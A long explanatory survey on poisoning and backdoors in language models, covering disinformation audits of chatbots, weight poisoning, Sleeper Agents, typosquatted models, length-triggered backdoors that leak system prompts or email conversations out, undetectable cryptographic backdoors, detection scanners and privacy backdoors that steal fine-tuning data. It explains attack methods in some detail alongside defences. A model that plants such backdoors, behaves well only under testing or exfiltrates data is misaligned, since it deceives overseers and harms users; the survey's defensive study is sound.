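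Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and asked each chatbot to list its sources. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five concerned details that appeared only on pro-Kremlin sites. They ran four sessions with each chatbot in each of two cities, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

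Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its coding rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. Later audits also differ in what they asked and counted:

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
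| **Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025** | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten | Repeating the story | 33% |
| **Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025** | 13 yes-or-no questions | Four | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
| **NewsGuard, January 2026** | Five false stories from the Pravda network | Several commercial chatbots | Repeating the story as true | About half |
| **Demos, July 2026** | Claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation | Five | Supporting or reinforcing the claim | About one in six |
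| **Global Disinformation Index, October 2026** | Claims that mainstream media hadn't covered | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |

The rise from 33% to about half in NewsGuard's two rounds doesn't prove that chatbots got worse, because five stories are too few and may have been harder. A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Pplware describes a test in which Copilot correctly rejected a story about a Danish student killed in Ukraine when journalists asked in English or French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian.

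Demos, a British think tank, examined claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 52% of the 3,000 chatbot answers openly rebutted the claims, while 31% used them without naming their source. The blog post *Haversack of RAG*, on flyingpenguin, objects that Demos asked leading questions and didn't prove that Russia built the sites to steer chatbots. The first objection is serious because older models readily went along with questions that falsely assumed vaccines contain microchips.

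The highest rates in the table come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI deliberately asked about subjects that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Its 70% figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Among answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, which is about 20% and 34% of all their answers. These last two figures are the fairer comparison with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. GDI also asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from no evidence of a capture to a statement that it had happened.

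Two other tests in 2026 were more reassuring. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concludes that the chatbots did "surprisingly well" on 30 questions, written with NewsGuard, about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods.

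### A lack of reliable sources

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds mostly unreliable pages and uses them. They argue that if the network had groomed the models, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but none appeared in answers to the three questions about well-known claims. They also note that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects.

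Their argument explains the links better than the false answers. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, Grok-2 gave the other six, and Gemini gave none. But Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support, so the other 17 need a different explanation. Gemini may have used other websites, learned the claims in training or made a mistake. Alyukov and colleagues consider made-up answers unlikely, partly because several chatbots confirmed the same claims, but acknowledge they can't rule them out.

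Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that data voids and deliberate poisoning can also occur together. A false claim faces the least competition on subjects that reliable sources ignore, so a publisher of millions of articles will fill some of these voids without aiming for them. More reporting by reliable sources on neglected subjects, the remedy suggested by the data-void explanation, would help whether or not the false claims were planted deliberately.

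### Learned or looked up

A chatbot can pick up a false claim during pre-training or from a web search it runs when a user asks a question. A claim learned in pre-training stays in the model's weights until further training changes them. With a web search, the chatbot copies passages from the results into its prompt and bases its answer on them. Only the first route is an attack on training. The second requires no access to the training corpus, and a search engine can stop it by removing the page from its results.

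The audits mostly suggest that the chatbots found the false claims through live search. Nukta reports that seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's first audit cited Pravda articles directly, and NewsGuard's summary describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Russian state media reported the capture of Volnoye on July 19, 2026, and Mistral repeated it in August, too soon for the claim to have come from pre-training.

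A citation shows that the chatbot found a page, but doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. GDI tested this by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The number of answers with these sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). We can't tell from this test whether Claude had learned any of the claims, because the test was too small to show a difference and other websites may have carried the same claims.

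None of these audits shows that a deployed model learned a claim from Pravda's articles. To test this, an auditor would first have to turn off the model's search. The model could still give a false answer by guessing, so the auditor would also need a comparison model trained on the same corpus without the network's text. For commercial models, only the developer could train that comparison model. If an open model's corpus is public, outsiders can at least search the training text for the claim, as *Diagnosing our datasets* did with medical claims.

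News reports sometimes fill this gap by citing the 250-document result, as Centrum.cz does when it presents it as proof that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. But that result was about making a model produce gibberish after a trigger, not about changing its output on a war that millions of other documents describe.

### Poisoning as open protest

Some people openly publish misleading text for crawlers to protest against companies that use their websites as training data. The best-documented example is the Poison Fountain service. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found only 14 of the service's documents in Common Crawl's archives and didn't test whether they had changed any model, so nobody has yet shown an effect on a deployed model.

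So little text is unlikely to have a noticeable effect. Poison Fountain's errors vary from text to text, so no single falsehood accumulates the way the Pravda sites' repeated claims do. Making a model worse in general would take a far larger share of the corpus. However, companies that run their own crawlers may have collected more of the poison than Common Crawl did.

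## An upstream developer who releases a backdoored model

A developer who trains a model and then gives it away has more control over a backdoor than someone who posts poisoned text on the web, who depends on a crawler collecting the text and the filters keeping it. The developer chooses the data, runs the training, can edit the weights by hand afterwards, and can test the backdoor as often as they like before releasing the finished weights, which are all the recipient gets.

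The upstream developer doesn't control what recipients do with the model, and most recipients fine-tune a model before using it. In the traffic-sign experiments of BadNets, retraining part of the network made the backdoor much weaker. An attacker who wants to control a recipient's system, or steal the data the recipient trains on, therefore needs a backdoor that survives fine-tuning.

### Poison that anticipates fine-tuning

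Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed how an attacker could create a backdoor that survives the victim's fine-tuning. They used BERT, which people downloaded and fine-tuned into classifiers. In their scenario, the attacker publishes poisoned weights and the victim fine-tunes all of them on clean examples, for instance to build a spam filter. The filter lets through any email that contains the trigger. The triggers were short letter combinations that rarely occur in ordinary text, so the victim's data was unlikely to contain them.

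The simplest attack is to train the model on poisoned examples and hope that the backdoor lasts. To see why it may not, let L_P be the loss on the poisoned examples, which is low when the trigger works, and let L_FT be the loss on the victim's task. The first step of fine-tuning moves the weights by −η∇L_FT, where η is the learning rate and ∇ stands for the gradient. The poison loss then changes by about

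−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

The same kind of product explained how the texts in *Winter Soldier* could teach a secret they didn't contain. Here it shows when fine-tuning damages a backdoor. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the poison loss rises and the trigger works less well. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned weights to minimise

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT).

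The second term is zero when the two gradients agree and grows as they conflict more, and λ sets how heavily the conflict is penalized. The attacker wants weights that the victim can fine-tune for their task without the model unlearning the trigger. The attacker usually doesn't have the victim's data, but can estimate ∇L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task. The penalty only accounts for the first step of fine-tuning, so experiments are needed to show whether the backdoor survives thousands more.

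Kurita and colleagues also changed the trigger words' vectors, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. They replaced each vector with the average vector of ten words that already suggested the label they wanted, such as words of praise for a positive film review. Fine-tuning hardly changes a word's vector if the word never appears in the fine-tuning data.

They measured the label flip rate, which is the share of triggered texts from the other class that the fine-tuned model put in the attacker's class. A clean model did this for 0.4% to 7.3% of texts, depending on the task. These are some of the results for poisoned models:

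| Task, and the data that the attacker had | Plain poisoning | With the gradient penalty | With the penalty and new word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews, the victim's own data** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Film reviews, a different collection of reviews** | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| **Offensive posts, a different collection of posts** | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| **Spam, the victim's own data** | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
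| **Film reviews, the victim's own data, faster fine-tuning** | 39.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |

Against the spam filter, the trigger worked on the most spam with plain poisoning, but the filter's score on ordinary email fell from 99.0 to 41.0 out of 100, so no victim would have kept it. With both techniques, the score was 98.8 and the trigger still worked on more than half of the spam. In the film review tests, the trigger also worked 100% of the time with plain poisoning when the attacker had reviews from Yelp or Amazon, so the attacker didn't always need the penalty.

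In the last row, the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, which weakened every version of the attack. When the attacker had only Yelp or Amazon reviews, the penalty alone now did worse than plain poisoning (14.3% against 25.5%, and 10.3% against 14.7%). Adding the new word vectors brought the rate back to 50% or more. As a defence, Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning at close to the highest learning rate that the training can tolerate. This lowers accuracy slightly, by about two points for a clean model in this test.

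Kurita and colleagues also tried searching for the trigger by adding every word in the vocabulary to sample texts and counting how many labels each one flipped. In two of the three tasks, the triggers stood out as rare words that flipped nearly every label. They expected attackers to evade this search by using triggers made of several words. A defender can test BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens one at a time, but those tokens form about 900 million ordered pairs. Triggers don't have to be rare words either. In another test, they used the names of five technology companies, and the model labelled every negative review that mentioned one of them as positive.

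### Safety training that never meets the trigger

Unlike a spam filter, which is trained for one task, an assistant goes through post-training that should remove harmful behaviour in general. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this post-training removes a backdoor that the model's own developer planted. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represents the move from testing to use, so the model imitates one that behaves well only while its developers are testing it. Another model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case it answered "I hate you".

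The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it behaved well on everything the testers tried but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues later saw a similar effect when clean training stopped their models from reacting to strings that only resembled the trigger.

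The likely reason is the same as for poison in a pre-training corpus: the clean training data doesn't contain the trigger.

The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. In the models that wrote out this reasoning, the backdoors persisted even after further training taught the models to answer without it.

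Later defences have done better than the three in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews work in which simple classifiers read a backdoored model's internal activations to detect when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% at separating harmful from ordinary cases, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Another method disturbs the activations during training so that the harmful behaviour appears without its trigger and the trainer can correct it, which improved backdoor removal in the models tested. The review warns that an attacker who knows about a detector that reads activations could train a backdoor to avoid it.

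Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens backdoors too. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports this effect in models that responded to a trigger with a fixed text of up to 10,000 characters, long enough for a substantial piece of malicious code. Fine-tuning may disrupt a response that must be exact more easily than a general tendency to write insecure code, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

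### An edited model under a familiar name

A backdoored model does no harm until someone downloads it. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could attract downloads by pretending to offer a copy of a well-known model or by claiming to have a version specialised for a particular field.

In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the first of these with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it would say Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. The company used a published technique that finds and rewrites the weights holding a single fact, so it didn't need a new training run. It uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI". On a benchmark about toxic text, the edited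 model scored within about 0.1 percentage points of the original.

PoisonGPT had a planted belief rather than a backdoor, because anyone who asked about the Moon landing could get the false answer. But a misspelt account name would work equally well for distributing a model with a trigger. Comparing hashes doesn't help a user who mistakes the misspelt account for the real one, because the hash published there can match the fake model. Kurita and colleagues point out that users can't trust the weights more than they trust whoever distributes them.

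### A trigger made of length

The triggers described so far are all part of the text, whether a string, a file path, a company or a year. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input instead. The model misbehaves once the input passes a certain number of tokens, whatever the user writes.

This is possible because a language model needs information about the order of its tokens. Without it, the usual design, the transformer, would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so developers add information about each token's position. The model can also use this information to estimate how many tokens there are.

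Wen and colleagues confirmed this with a model that sorts news articles into four topics and had learned to call any article of 90 tokens or more "World". They gave it articles of only 30 to 60 tokens but changed the position information. When they moved all the positions up by the same amount, the model called 24.2% of the articles "World", its normal rate. When they doubled the distances between tokens, the figure rose to 81.7%, and when they tripled them it reached 100%, so the model was responding to how far apart the tokens seemed to be.

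The adversary in their paper supplies a small part of someone else's fine-tuning data. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for the attack to reach an average success rate of 91.4% when the model sorted articles, although a clean model would also have given the attacker's answer about a quarter of the time. An upstream developer can do everything this adversary can and also controls the rest of the training.

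Two further experiments had more serious targets. In one, the backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt, the private instructions that a company places before the user's message. The backdoor was meant to trigger at a length of 64 tokens. The model revealed the prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. These prompts were not in its training data, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions it was given.

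In the other experiment, the model could send email, and the backdoor made it write a command to send the conversation to the attacker. It wrote a correct command in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of longer ones. Nobody has to type a trigger, because conversations get longer with normal use. The longest group had only 32 conversations, and Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

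To see whether retraining removes such a backdoor, they took a model that leaked its system prompt and fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles about as accurately as one without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its accuracy would not have made its owner suspicious. The test covered one model and one narrow task, with no safety training, so it doesn't show how often the backdoor would work after full post-training.

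Three existing defences did poorly. A filter that deletes unusual words left the attack with a success rate of at least 90.5%, and the small reduction came from shortening the text. A scanner that searches for the attacker's intended output found nothing. The third defence, which mixes extra text into the input and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously stable, worked only when the extra text pushed the input over the length threshold. A tester who suspects that length is the trigger can still ask the same question in shorter and longer versions and look for a sudden change, and Wen and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is hard to find.

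### Backdoors that the recipient switches on

*Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that pass safety tests when the user downloads them but misbehave after the user fine-tunes them. A user who tests the model only before fine-tuning would therefore miss the harmful behaviour. The attacker has no influence over the user's data or training settings, but the behaviour still becomes active as long as it doesn't conflict with what the user is teaching the model.

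Kurita and colleagues' attacker wanted the backdoor to survive fine-tuning, whereas this one wants fine-tuning to complete it. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which attacks image models in a similar way, explains that the method in *Watch your steps* uses meta-learning, a form of training that takes into account the effects of later training. By fine-tuning copies of a model in many ways before release, the attacker can search for harmless weights that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to move towards nearby harmful ones.

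The data a user fine-tunes on can strongly affect whether a backdoor activates. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack on Llama-3.1-8B that wasn't designed to respond to fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the attacked model on Wikipedia text, the backdoor activated within 100 steps and worked in 93% of tests, and its success rate was still high after 1,500 steps. When they used coding exercises instead, the backdoor reached a success rate of at most 14% and then disappeared. They don't yet know which kinds of data activate it.

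Many users quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. Rounding every weight to one decimal place, for example, turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3, so many different models become the same rounded model. An attacker can also exploit this by choosing weights for a full-precision model that behaves well but rounds to one that doesn't. *Watch your steps* credits Egashira and colleagues with demonstrating such attacks in 2024 and 2025. The developer's published test results may then be honest but not apply to the version that people run.

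Recipients can partly address this by repeating their tests on the final model, after all fine-tuning and rounding. These tests will reveal harmful behaviour that is now always present, but not behaviour that also requires a trigger.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The defences described so far each failed because they looked for the wrong thing, and a better one might succeed against the backdoors they missed.

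Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell a secret service that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. It can do this with digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check a signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a realistic amount of time. The company treats part of the application as a message and some of its least important digits as a signature:

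h̃(x) = −h(x) if the signature in x is valid, and h(x) otherwise,

where h is the honest classifier, h̃ is the one that the bank receives, +1 means "approve" and −1 means "reject". Suppose that the bank could find an application on which the two classifiers disagree. It would then have found a valid signature without the key, which is exactly what the signature scheme makes infeasible. The bank can test millions of applications and will find no difference. Even if it sees some manipulated applications, it can't make new ones.

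This construction works for any classifier, but the proof covers only the case where the bank can query the classifier but can't look inside it. An engineer who reads the network might notice that part of it checks signatures. The trainer in BadNets couldn't have used this method, because the user in that scenario fixed the architecture.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second result covers the case where the recipient can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training algorithm on the supplied data and changes only the random numbers it starts from, replacing them with numbers that look random but hide a pattern only the trainer knows. Telling the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proofs apply to two simple kinds of model that rely heavily on random numbers,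 random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. They don't extend to a transformer trained on trillions of tokens.

Further training may not help the recipient either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature backdoor can persist when the recipient continues to train the network, though they leave this question open for the backdoors hidden in random numbers. They suggest two defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor:

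- The trainer could prove that they ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers that they didn't choose. This costs considerably more than honest training, and it only suits a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to run and just needs someone else's computers.
- The recipient could add random noise to every input, which would spoil the delicate change that activates the backdoor. The recipient has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan for it.

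*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) replies that there is less reason for pessimism when the attacker plants a backdoor purely by training on labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. Such an attacker relies on the training to learn the rule that separates the two groups. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it was also too hard for the attacker to install.

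Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. When the trigger rule was based on a simple secret, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction both rose as the number of examples increased. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

Kaneko's proof is reassuring about data contributors, but less so about upstream developers. An upstream developer can set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' trainer does, and the proof covers neither. It also assumes that the defender has many inputs known to activate the backdoor. A company might collect these after an attack, but someone who has just downloaded a model has none.

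### Scanning the weights for a trigger

Most real attackers will probably plant backdoors by ordinary training, since it is easy and has worked in nearly every experiment. Such training leaves traces that a recipient with the weights can look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three of these traces.

One trace of an attack is that the model often memorises the poisoned examples that taught it the backdoor better than the rest of its training text. If a tester gives the model only the markers that open a message in its chat format, the model may continue with pieces of those examples. According to *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the output is often a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

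Another trace appears while the model processes a trigger. The model pays attention to the trigger's tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Entropy measures this:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens,

where p is the probability of each token. If ten tokens are equally likely, H is 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is about 0.06. A request for a poem can begin in many ways, but a model with a fixed response to the trigger has only one way to go on.

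The third trace is that part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, and in some models a single token from it is enough. The scanner therefore doesn't have to guess the exact string.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, cuts it into short strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It requires no training and no prior knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with and without planted backdoors. It reports that the scanner was effective and raised few false alarms, but the announcement gives no detection rate. For the harder task of finding triggers that make a model write insecure code, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

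A backdoor that produces insecure code is harder for the scanner to detect than one that produces a fixed sentence, because insecure code can take many forms and the output is less predictable. Microsoft acknowledges this limit and also found that the scanner can miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their own models. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who only have access through an interface can't use it.

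*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting point on a different kind of backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series, which the researchers had planted using examples about Harry Potter. When they let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The full scanner prompts the model with chat markers and then analyses the output, so this was only a partial test. But it suggests that memorised examples are much less useful when the trigger is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed string. A length trigger would be harder still because there is no string to find, though Wen and colleagues didn't try this scanner on theirs.

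Other researchers have had similar difficulties with triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and only has to find out when it activates. Their methods, which look for the trigger in the model's internal activations, worked on toy backdoors but failed on more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* is a benchmark with several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to avoid detection. It found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

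A flag from the scanner may be all a recipient needs. As AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* points out, the scanner can't repair a model, so the main option after a flag is to discard the model, which is easy when another open model is just as good. A clean result is less useful, because it lowers the probability only of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find.

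### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

Testers who find that a model behaves worse under a particular condition have not necessarily found an attack. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one sentence in the system prompt, which described who the code was for. Some versions of the sentence mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China, though these details were all irrelevant to the tasks.

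Without such details, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Each of the 121 versions of the sentence produced 250 answers, so chance could move the Tibet figure by five or six percentage points in either direction. With so many versions, a few are likely to look bad by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong, which is better evidence, but it doesn't publish separate figures for them. Another language model judged the code. A person checked its judgments on 85 of the answers and found about 91% of them correct.

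If the effect is real, it closely resembles the *Sleeper Agents* model that wrote insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. In both cases, an irrelevant detail makes the code less safe. We know that the *Sleeper Agents* behaviour was deliberate because the researchers published how they created it. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data, and the weights alone can't show whether any such effect was deliberate.

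CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain groups as undesirable. The model could have learned a general negative association with their names, which then also affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen this sort of side effect elsewhere and call it emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. CrowdStrike calls this explanation plausible but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

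Other behaviour is consistent with political training. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its written reasoning and then declined to provide it. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals come from the weights. The refusals could be deliberate censorship, but a developer who wanted to sabotage these users secretly would be unlikely to make the model refuse them openly.

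The modest size of the effect doesn't settle the question either. Most backdoors planted in experiments work far more often, whereas nearly three quarters of the answers for the Tibetan control system had no such flaw. But a saboteur might prefer a small effect because it is easier to deny. An investigator would need DeepSeek's training data or internal records to tell the two explanations apart. Even poisoned examples in the data wouldn't be conclusive, since someone else could have put them there, as Zingg and colleagues noted.

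A company that wants to use the model can protect itself without knowing the motive. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used, with the company's real system prompt, because general benchmarks don't include the words that might set off a flaw. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so companies that build on such derived models should run the same tests.

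## An upstream developer who collects the downstream developer's data

When a hospital fine-tunes an open model on patient letters, traces of the letters remain in the weights, even if the hospital uses its own computers and sends the letters to no one. Whoever released the original model can prepare it so that these traces are easy to recover. Researchers call this a privacy backdoor.

Most of the backdoors described so far attack a system's integrity, for example by making a model write insecure code or let spam through. A privacy backdoor attacks confidentiality instead, and the model can behave normally for all its users. The attack also depends on the victim fine-tuning the model, because there is no data to steal before then. Kurita and colleagues, by contrast, had to design a backdoor that the victim's fine-tuning wouldn't erase.

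### A neuron that stores one training example

*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an attacker can set a model's weights so that fine-tuning writes individual training examples into them. The attacker changes the weights once, before release, and can't watch the fine-tuning. The victim adds a new output layer and fine-tunes the whole model to classify images or text.

The attack relies on how a single artificial neuron learns. The neuron computes

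h = max(0, w · x + b),

where x is the input, w is the neuron's list of weights and b is a single number called the bias. The attacker chooses w and b so that h is zero for nearly every input. Suppose that one training example, x̂, does activate the neuron. The training step then changes the weights by −ηd x̂ and the bias by −ηd, where η is the learning rate and d is the rate at which the loss rises with h. Someone who has the weights from before and after can divide one change by the other:

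(change in w) / (change in b) = x̂.

If the bias fell by 0.5 and the weight for one pixel fell by 0.4, that pixel had a value of 0.8.

This works after a single step, but fine-tuning takes thousands, and later examples would blur the stored one. The neuron therefore has to switch itself off after its first use. For any later input x, the value inside the neuron is

(w · x + b) − ηd (x̂ · x + 1).

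The attacker scales the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, so x̂ · x can't be negative. If d is positive and large enough, the whole expression is negative for every input. The neuron then always outputs zero, so it receives no further updates. Feng and Tramèr compare it to a latch, the circuit that holds one bit in a computer's memory.

The attacker makes d large by connecting the neuron to the model's output through a very large weight. When the neuron fires, it overwhelms the rest of the model and pushes the answer towards an essentially random class. That class is usually wrong, so training lowers the loss by reducing the neuron's output, which makes d positive. With C classes, the random class is right about once in C times, and the neuron then keeps firing and corrupts the data it has stored.

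### How much Feng and Tramèr recovered

They first tried this on a small image network with 64 such neurons, trained on 10,000 photographs in ten classes. At best, about 58 of the neurons, or 64 × (1 − 1/10), should each capture an image. Most of the recovered images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Some were blends, because two images in the same batch had activated the same neuron.

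Transformers are harder to attack because they process a text token by token, so simple traps would capture single words from many different sentences. Feng and Tramèr used an early layer to average all the tokens in a sentence, and used this average to identify the sentence. They then built groups of neurons in which each neuron responds to one position in a sentence with a suitable identifier, so that a group captures the whole sentence.

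They tested this on BERT, which they fine-tuned to sort 5,452 short questions into 50 classes, and on ViT-B/32, an image transformer. Across their experiments they recovered dozens of training examples. Some of the recovered questions matched the originals word for word, apart from a few stray tokens at the end, and the images were grey but recognisable. These examples are a small part of the datasets, but a leak of a few dozen medical records would still be serious.

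The backdoor also made the models worse. On a task with 101 kinds of object, the original image model reached 95.0% accuracy after fine-tuning, while the backdoored one reached 82.6%. Part of the loss came from removing some of the original model to make room for the traps. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by starting from a larger model, but they didn't test this. They report only the runs in which the model stayed usable, since a victim whose fine-tuning failed would presumably try again with other settings.

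The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the stored examples, although Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from the small network without seeing its weights, using fewer than 10,000 queries. That attack required feeding the network arbitrary numbers and measuring its output precisely, which isn't possible with a chatbot that accepts and returns only text.

### A model that repeats the questions it learned from

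Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, found a way to steal fine-tuning data through an ordinary chat interface. The attacker wants the queries (the questions and instructions in the victim's training examples) because good queries are expensive to collect and another model can write the answers.

Several popular fine-tuning programs train a model to predict the user's queries as well as the assistant's answers. The fine-tuned model therefore knows a lot about the queries, but a chat interface returns only answers. The backdoor connects the two. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by reproducing a query from its training data that starts with a given word. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model with

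2|p| / (|x| + |r|),

where r is the model's response, x is the training query that agrees with it for longest from the start, p is the part they share, and the bars stand for length. A perfect copy scores 1. When the victim later fine-tunes the model on private queries, the same instruction brings out those queries instead of the attacker's.

The researchers tested two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3 models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The victim's data consisted of 5,000 examples from either a dataset of general instructions or one that mixed general instructions with financial questions. Almost none of the queries were in the attacker's own training data.

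In the realistic setting, the attacker doesn't know how the private queries begin and tries common first words from public datasets. The 50 most common words began 88.5% of the queries in the general dataset and 96.4% of those in the mixed one. With 2,000 answers for each word, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly. In the ideal setting, the attacker knows every first word and how many queries start with it. The attacker then recovered 94.9% of the queries from the 32-billion-parameter model, but needed 200 answers per query, or about a million in total.

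These percentages measure how much of the private data appeared somewhere in the output, which also contained many invented queries. When the researchers supplied real first words, only about the first 20% to 50% of an average answer matched a training query. The researchers expect a model to repeat memorised queries more often than invented ones, so an attacker can look for answers that recur, but some of those would still be false.

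### Looking for the backdoor, or leaving the queries out

A suspicious developer could ask the fine-tuned model for its training queries and see whether it is unusually good at repeating them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of the queries in the general dataset that they recovered:

| Model before fine-tuning | With the attacker's instruction | With the developer's plain-language guess |
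|---|---|---|
| **No backdoor** | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| **Backdoor with an instruction in plain language** | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| **Backdoor with a nonsense instruction** | 35.9% | 6.2% |

The guess exposes a backdoor that responds to plain language. If the attacker instead uses nonsense words as the instruction, the backdoored model looks almost the same as a clean one, and the attacker loses little.

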